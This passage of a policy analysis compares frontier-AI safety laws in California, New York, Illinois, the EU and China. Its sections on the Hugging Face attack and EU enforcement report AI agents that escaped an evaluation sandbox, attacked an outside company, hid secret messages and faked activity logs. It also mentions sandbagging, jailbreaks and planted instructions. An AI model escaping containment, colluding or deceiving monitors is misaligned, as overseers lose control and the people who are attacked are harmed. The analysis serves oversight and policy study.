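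Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care, does not ban unreasonably risky releases, and does not require a shutdown mechanism or audits. In summer 2025, State Assembly members amended the bill to make developers at least disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final text omits that duty too. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

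The final version also dropped the attorney general's power to make rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is a slow way to update a law meant to adapt to evidence, and the department's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, concern only which models and companies the law should cover.

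SB 53 contains roughly half of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues proposed. The most important one it omits may be letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's, which SB 1047 had included. Without it, a company with a poor framework has little legal reason to improve it when a rival publishes a better one.

SB 53 deals most directly with research in its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for developing safe AI and giving more people access to computing power. Even the planning starts only if the legislature funds it.

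### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Besides publishing a safety plan, developers would have had to take "appropriate" precautions against an unreasonable risk of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

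Illinois's SB 315 followed in 2026 and added outside audits, the most important part of SB 1047 that California had given up. Auditors don't need any advance in safety science to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the dates it claimed and with the results it published. Judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder, because the field has few accepted standards. The easier kind of audit would make frameworks describe more accurately what companies do, but a company whose framework promised little would pass easily.

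Even simple audits need auditors, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected to New York's original bill partly because there might not be enough independent ones. California's two September 2026 laws on evaluators are a sensible first response to that shortage.

Some people who distrust detailed regulation support the three states' laws. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds value in states trying different approaches, but warns that disagreements about definitions and scope have often held up legislation. The three states did adopt the same definition of a reportable incident, which proved to be a weakness in the summer of 2026.

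### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" risk for cyber attack under its own framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The framework called for extra safeguards at this risk level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

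OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report for the new model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the original wording was ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

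Even under OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed it did not, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

So a process rule avoids only some of the problems caused by immature science. California did not have to define a dangerous level of autonomy when it wrote SB 53, but a court may have to decide what level OpenAI meant and whether the model had reached it. A state agency with rule-making power could reduce this problem by requiring companies to name the test that triggers each safeguard.

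The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported the same month that the office was "beefing up" its AI expertise.

### The Hugging Face attack

A harder test of the law's incident reports came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure how well the models could hack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

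An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is reportable under the first kind only if someone is killed or injured.

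In the fourth kind, which involves no actual harm, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the law more closely and finds that the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills on a set task, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on an outside company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and fell far short of mass casualties.

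When they wrote in July, they also did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but by then the state's official had already said that the attack was not reportable. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law's underlying mistake is to require proof of deception and increased risk before a company has to report, when reports are meant to help establish both.

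The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. It has to give the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. None of this would show how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had or how long OpenAI took to notice.

The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let investigators examine it on the company's terms. The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They still made valuable findings within those limits, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But a company that controls the scope of an investigation can keep its own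 mistakes out of it.

A spokesperson for the emergency office said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but a law about losing control of AI should bring to light an attack that a developer's own models planned and carried out. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose failed safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt. To limit the burden, they would allow more time for non-urgent reports and keep sensitive details confidential. They would also let an agency revise the list of reportable events and demand further information.

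Meanwhile, state officials have turned to other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter in which several states argue that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Those statutes long predate frontier AI, but they give officials a way to demand information that SB 53 did not provide.

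### Has the law changed research?

Nobody can yet measure SB 53's effect on safety research. The law does not require companies to report what they spend on such research, and the largest developers had frameworks before 2026, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in 2027. They will be anonymous and aggregated, and will contain little if most serious incidents fall below the threshold.

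The best example of SB 53 having a real effect may be OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber attack, and that it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so ignoring the rule would have exposed it to a penalty. But OpenAI had written the rule before SB 53 existed, and its models' recent attack on another company probably mattered more than a possible $1 million fine.

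OpenAI said its new security measures had required a lot of engineering work and delayed its research. It then asked California to make all large developers monitor their models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The request fits the argument that companies underinvest in safety when their rivals don't have to pay for it too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, sees another possible motive, since the extra cost could keep smaller competitors out. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could be both necessary and convenient for OpenAI. Limiting the duties to large developers, as SB 53 mostly does, would reduce the damage to competition.

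Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law sets a very low floor, because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. He is right, but the honesty requirement is still useful. Before 2026, a complaint that OpenAI had ignored its own framework would have been a matter only for journalists. Now it raises a legal question that the company has to answer carefully. That gives staff who want to keep a safety promise a stronger argument inside the company, though it doesn't help them if the company never made the promise.

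The law may also discourage some research. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty rewards a company for assessing less or assessing badly. The state could fix this fairly easily by requiring certain assessments at fixed intervals, without prescribing the methods.

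Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, welcomed SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". A year later, both contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study of how to carry out the law, published by the Carnegie Endowment. The study still calls the law a critical first step. It advises California to build up its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves several basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

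The study's contributors know the subject well, but they are not neutral judges of the approach. Some of them helped write the 2025 report that inspired the law, and one of that report's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. Even so, their list of what is missing consists largely of ways to verify companies' claims. SB 53 has some provisions for checking those claims, but it mostly relies on trusting the companies.

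### Salib's argument for an imperfect bill

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks people who worry about catastrophic risk should accept bills like these despite their faults. Salib (2025) defended New York's original RAISE Act in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*. He was puzzled by writers who agreed that AI might cause a disaster and that targeted laws were necessary, but opposed every actual bill.

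Salib wrote that the critics' complaints were often true but would apply to almost any law. Every statute contains vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. Rejecting a bill for such reasons makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect it. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation and thought the average AI bill was far worse than RAISE. He also saw no prospect of a federal safety law under President Trump.

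Critics also feared a patchwork of conflicting state laws. Salib answered that a first law cannot conflict with laws that do not exist, and that later states would probably copy it. He was largely right, as the states' shared definition of an incident shows. But New York and Illinois also copied the mistake, so the same attack could fall outside all three laws. An imperfect first bill may therefore do more harm than Salib allowed for, because its wording can become the standard in other states.

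The history of SB 1047 supports him more strongly. Its opponents hoped for a better law, but the one California passed a year after the veto was weaker. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports his claim. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if there was no deception or injury.

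A weak law can also make it harder to pass a stronger one. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the veto, a spokesperson pointed to SB 53 as his response to frontier AI. But amending a law is easier than starting again, and even OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. The main sponsors of the three state laws no longer think transparency is enough. In September 2026 they called on the leading companies to slow development under an independently verified agreement until safety research catches up (*Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, Senator Scott Wiener's office).

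Calvin believes that SB 1047's audits and duty to take precautions could have helped prevent incidents like the one at OpenAI. This is harder to judge, because a yearly audit might have come at the wrong time or missed the flaw that the agents exploited. But an auditor with access to the company's records could at least have asked about the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May.

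## The EU AI Act: duties that waited for technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI in two ways. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it sets broad requirements and relies on standards bodies for the technical detail. For the most capable general-purpose models, it requires developers to assess and reduce risks using the best methods available at the time. The standards came too late, so in June 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the science of testing those models is probably less settled than that of testing hiring software.

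### A hiring tool's accuracy

The Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk because it affects who gets work. A company that sells such software must run a risk management process, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under Article 15, the software must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and be robust, meaning it copes with errors and unusual inputs. The seller must state the level of accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions.

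Article 15 does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or which measure to use. The measure matters because a useless tool can be right most of the time. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 applicants could do a job well. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 950 of them, or 95%. Another tool might find 40 of the 50 good applicants and wrongly pass 100 weak ones. It is right about only 890 people (40 + 850), or 89%, but employers would prefer it because it finds most of the good applicants.

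A better formula would not be enough, because an employer only learns how well people work by hiring them, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have done well. The seller could instead compare the tool with recruiters' past decisions, but then a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices gets a high score.

A harmonised standard was supposed to settle such questions, and a seller who followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* reports that accuracy and robustness are two separate items in the European Commission's request to the standards bodies.

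No accuracy standard exists yet. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate accuracy standard, two days after the accuracy duty was originally due to apply. An older project covered accuracy and robustness together, and DIN lists its draft for January 2027.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the planned accuracy standard will contain terms, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". So it may cover how to measure and report accuracy, but it probably won't set a minimum accuracy for hiring tools. The seller would still have to decide how accurate its tool must be, and a regulator or court might later disagree.

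### How the deadline moved

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, about a year before legislators adopted the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith is a specialist who writes about JTC 21, the AI committee that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up. The committee was supposed to finish the standards by August 2025.

| Date | Event |
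|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| August 2025 | The target date for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go out for comment |
| 29 June 2026 | Legislators adopt the postponement |
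| 2 August 2026 | Original date for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices |

To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip the final vote if national members had approved it at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Any comments would have to wait for the next version, so the first version of a standard may contain faults that the committee already knows about, although work on the second should start immediately.

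The first important standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its compliance work. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it took effect on 14 October 2026. A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has checked that it reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows only one other full European standard from the committee, on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

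The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules for hiring tools would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The final amendment made the latest dates the fixed start dates. Cooley, a law firm, cites the late standards as the main reason for the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems. Companies now know when the rules start, but the rules will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the accuracy standard is late again, the accuracy duty will apply without it unless legislators intervene again.

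The delay also exempts more products from the rules. A hiring tool that is lawfully on the market before December 2027 can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives its maker a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

The same amendment banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Legislators did not wait for a standard defining reasonable safeguards, which was sensible because the harm was already proven.

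### Why the standards were late

Unsettled science partly explains the delay. According to Smith, the EU asked for standards in some areas where there is "no existing state of the art". The order in which the standards are appearing supports him. The management standard came first, and a committee can describe good management without agreeing on how to measure anything. The accuracy standard, which depends on agreed measurements, is far behind.

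But the committee was also late with work that needed little new science. Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, is an ordinary software task. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft logging standard was due out for comment in February 2025, but it went out in May 2026, more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, was about eight months late at the same stage.

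Slow committees explain the delay better. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, with limited resources and a tight timetable. Its members have very different interests and must reach agreement. At one point, StandICT.eu publicly appealed for experts on accuracy and robustness. European standards are often late in older industries too. The revision of one cement standard has taken more than ten years, though Smith notes that AI is probably harder to standardize than cement.

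National governments were not ready either. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) takes this figure from a European Parliament briefing. The lack of preparation was a good reason to expect weak enforcement, but it did not delay the standards, and naming a contact office requires no progress in AI research.

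Lobbying is the hardest cause to assess. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that several business representatives asked for a later start, while citizens and non-governmental organisations objected. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for the two fixed dates that became law, but the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates. Their adoption therefore does not prove that the association's lobbying worked. In a case before the European Ombudsman, a complainant also questioned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts, but such questions do not show that companies slowed the work.

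Judging by its estimates, the Commission seems to have had motives besides the missing standards. It expected its proposals to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing a duty to train staff in the use of AI, a change unrelated to the standards. The Commission had also promised to reduce regulation to improve competitiveness. It published no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

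The EU could have kept the original date, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the seller of a hiring tool can assess its own product without a standard. The Act also lets the Commission write substitute specifications if standards are late. But compliance would have been more expensive and less certain, especially for small companies, which mostly asked for guidance and practical tools. Smith writes that when the EU introduced cybersecurity rules for radio equipment without a standard, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

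On this evidence, slow committees best explain the missed dates in general, and unsettled science best explains why the work on accuracy is so far behind. Political pressure for lighter regulation probably made legislators more willing to postpone the rules and to add concessions that the late standards did not require.

### The Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

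The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year and published it in July 2025, about two months late. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, analyse the risks of each model, decide before release whether those risks are acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

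The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, which goes beyond what most companies accept as best practice. The requirement can therefore become stricter without an amendment to the Code. Anthropic's replay experiments after its 2026 testing incidents could have this effect. If other researchers confirm that such replays work, a developer that relies only on the older tests will find it harder to call its evaluations state of the art.

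SB 53 has no such mechanism and holds companies only to their own frameworks. The Code's duty also differs from product liability law's state-of-the-art defence, which protects producers.

The Code requires evaluations to measure what they claim to measure, apply to situations outside the test and, where possible, give results that others can reproduce. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and they must allow for the possibility that the model is underperforming on purpose. These requirements are sound, but for some risks nobody knows how to meet them fully.

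Outside evaluators must also test a new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. If the company finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, but a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

The Code's eighth commitment requires companies to give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and adds a checklist for dividing up responsibilities. A duty like this might have helped OpenAI's former safety team, which complained that it could not get enough computing power. But the Code requires only "appropriate" resources, and the duty covers risk management,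 which may involve little original research.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

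These rules could start on time because they did not specify how to test a model. They also apply to only a few dozen companies under a single regulator, whereas the high-risk rules affect many businesses, some of them small, and authorities in 27 countries. A seller of hiring software with ten employees cannot keep up with the latest research as Google can, so the Code's approach would be hard to apply across the whole Act.

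### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

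Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. Even a simple request has some force because a company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer.

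In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when this one arrived, and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

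By October the Commission was asking about the attacks themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked both companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions, as the European Commission describes in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

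In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet announced a fine or ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

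As in California, an exemption for testing could be an obstacle. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers attacks during tests. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape is unlikely to be. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It may also matter whether each model was already on sale in the EU at the time.

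The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a later count put the AI safety unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results independently. This is a serious problem for a state-of-the-art duty, because the regulator must know the latest methods well enough to notice when a company is behind.

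### Did either duty lead to new methods?

The high-risk rules made a committee write down methods that had not existed as European standards. The cybersecurity draft, for example, contains objective criteria for judging whether a defence against manipulated inputs or data theft works well enough. This work is useful and might not have happened without the Act. But it mostly turns existing knowledge into rules that companies can follow, and a standards committee does not pay for experiments to fill gaps in that knowledge.

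There is little sign that the high-risk rules led companies to invest in research, and the rules' design may have discouraged it. A seller that developed its own accuracy test in 2025 risked finding that the official standard required a different one, so waiting was safer. The postponement prolonged this uncertainty. A duty with a firm date and no standard would have forced sellers to develop their own tests, though many might have chosen the cheapest one they could defend.

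The state-of-the-art duty gives companies a better reason to develop new methods. The Code says it should encourage developers to advance the state of the art, and it lets them use a different method if the result is at least as safe, so a company that finds a cheaper safeguard can benefit immediately. But a company that discovers a more expensive one raises the standard for itself and its rivals, which could make it reluctant to publish.

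Some practices have changed since the duty began, but none of the changes can be traced with confidence to the Act. Google, for example, now assesses loss of control, one of the four risks in the Code, much more fully than in 2025. But it was already working on the problem, and the summer's incidents gave every developer a strong reason to take it seriously. Anthropic ran its replay experiments before the Commission's formal request in October.

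The clearest new activity is at public bodies. Cornelißen reports that by September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing, and the scientific panel is planning work on evaluations and loss of control. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed and is now assessing their replies, which may contain the best evidence about the companies.

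## China's numerical safety tests for chatbots

China has given AI companies a safety score to reach, which Europe's standards bodies have not yet managed to do. Since February 2024, a Chinese standards committee has told developers that at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed harms. Most of these harms are content the government does not want a chatbot to write, such as calls for separatism. No score measures loss of control or help with biological weapons. Chinese research on those dangers has still grown quickly, but there is little sign that the tests caused this.

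### Approval before release

The tests support the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

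The measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their output more accurate. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. The measures themselves contain no scores. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, even if no damage has occurred.

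In practice, filing works much like a licence. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, describes a provincial review followed by a national one. Companies are in touch with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, weekly and sometimes daily. For about six months in 2023, companies with chatbots ready could not launch them because officials were still writing the standards. The host names none of the people he spoke to, so the details are hard to check. But a six-month delay probably costs a leading developer more than the maximum fine under California's SB 53.

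### The required scores

The scores come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a 2024 document from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Some of the companies that would take the tests helped to write them. The drafters included Baidu, Zhipu AI and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

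Each company builds three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 harms. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that the model should answer, on topics including China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", health, age and gender. The company then draws random samples from each bank. To check the answers to the first bank, people read them, software searches them for forbidden keywords, and a classifier sorts them.

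The table applies these rules to two imaginary models.

| Test | Smallest sample | Required result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 985 (98.5%) |
| Harmless answers, judged by keywords | 1,000 | At least 90% | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Harmless answers, judged by a classifier | 1,000 | At least 90% | 940 (94%) | 988 (98.8%) |
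| Refusals of forbidden questions | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | 299 (99.7%) |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) | 36 (12%) |

Model A passes, but Model B fails because it refuses 36 questions that it should have answered, even though it gives far fewer harmful answers than Model A. Perhaps its filter blocks every question that mentions an ethnic minority, including harmless ones about festivals. The limit on refusals is a good idea, because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

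Failing a test does not automatically keep a model off the market. Model B's developer would report that the model does not meet this requirement, describe what it has tried and explain how it plans to improve. The overall result would be "partially met", and officials would have to decide what to do. The company may do the whole assessment itself, as long as its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report.

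### What a passing score can hide

A 90% pass rate allows 100 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000. The tests also average over very different harms. A bank of 500 forbidden questions may contain as few as 20 on the promotion of terrorism, so a model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would pass with a refusal rate of 96%. An official who tried the chatbot would probably notice the problem, but no one could detect it from the score alone.

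A model can also pass by chance. One that would refuse 94% of all forbidden questions should fail, but it would reach 95% in about one in four random samples of 300. TC260 does not limit repeated attempts. Each company also writes its own questions, so one company's 96% may be much easier to achieve than another's. The committee gives no reason for choosing 90% or 95%.

The regulator could fix these faults fairly easily, without any scientific advance, if it set a separate pass mark for each harm, used larger samples and kept some questions secret. For much of the list, the harm is the text itself, so testers can judge an answer by reading it, and the state has already decided what it considers harmful. It is much harder to judge whether an answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon.

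### The harms on the list

The list has five parts:

- eight kinds of content that violate socialist values, from subversion and separatism to terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health
- five commercial offences, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to their physical or mental health
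- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

Some of these harms would be serious in any country, and a chatbot that endangers a user's mental health is a proven problem. But the list's emphasis is political. The 17 harms in its first two parts are the only ones the bank of forbidden questions must cover.

TC260-003 mentions catastrophic risks in one sentence, which tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone uses AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The standard has no question bank or score for these risks. Instructions for a weapon might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could pass without asking its model any questions about them. The tests also judge only answers to questions,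 so they reveal little about whether an agent would break into a computer while carrying out a task.

### The 2025 national standard

In April 2025 the government turned the technical document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps the 90% rate among its main requirements but moves the question banks and refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". The numbers are unchanged. The standard adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's own device, and it extends the question banks to every language and medium that a service supports. DeepSeek, by then one of China's best-known developers, joined the drafters.

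The sentence about deception, self-replication and weapons no longer appears among the requirements or the listed harms. The committee revised its document within 14 months, which is quick for a standard, but it refined its existing tests and dropped its one reference to catastrophic risk. This somewhat supports the worry that early rules keep attention on whatever legislators could measure at the time.

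Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. Companies that want approval still have a strong reason to follow it, because it is meant to support the filing process. But the Georgetown University editors of the English translation think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

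### Outside tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulated office.

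These results do not prove that China's tests failed. NIST does not say whether these versions had been through the Chinese filing process, which applies to a public service and not to the model alone. The service may include filters that are missing when someone runs the model separately. TC260-003 also does not require companies to include jailbreaks in their question banks, so a model could refuse 95% of forbidden questions when asked plainly and still answer them when someone uses a simple jailbreak.

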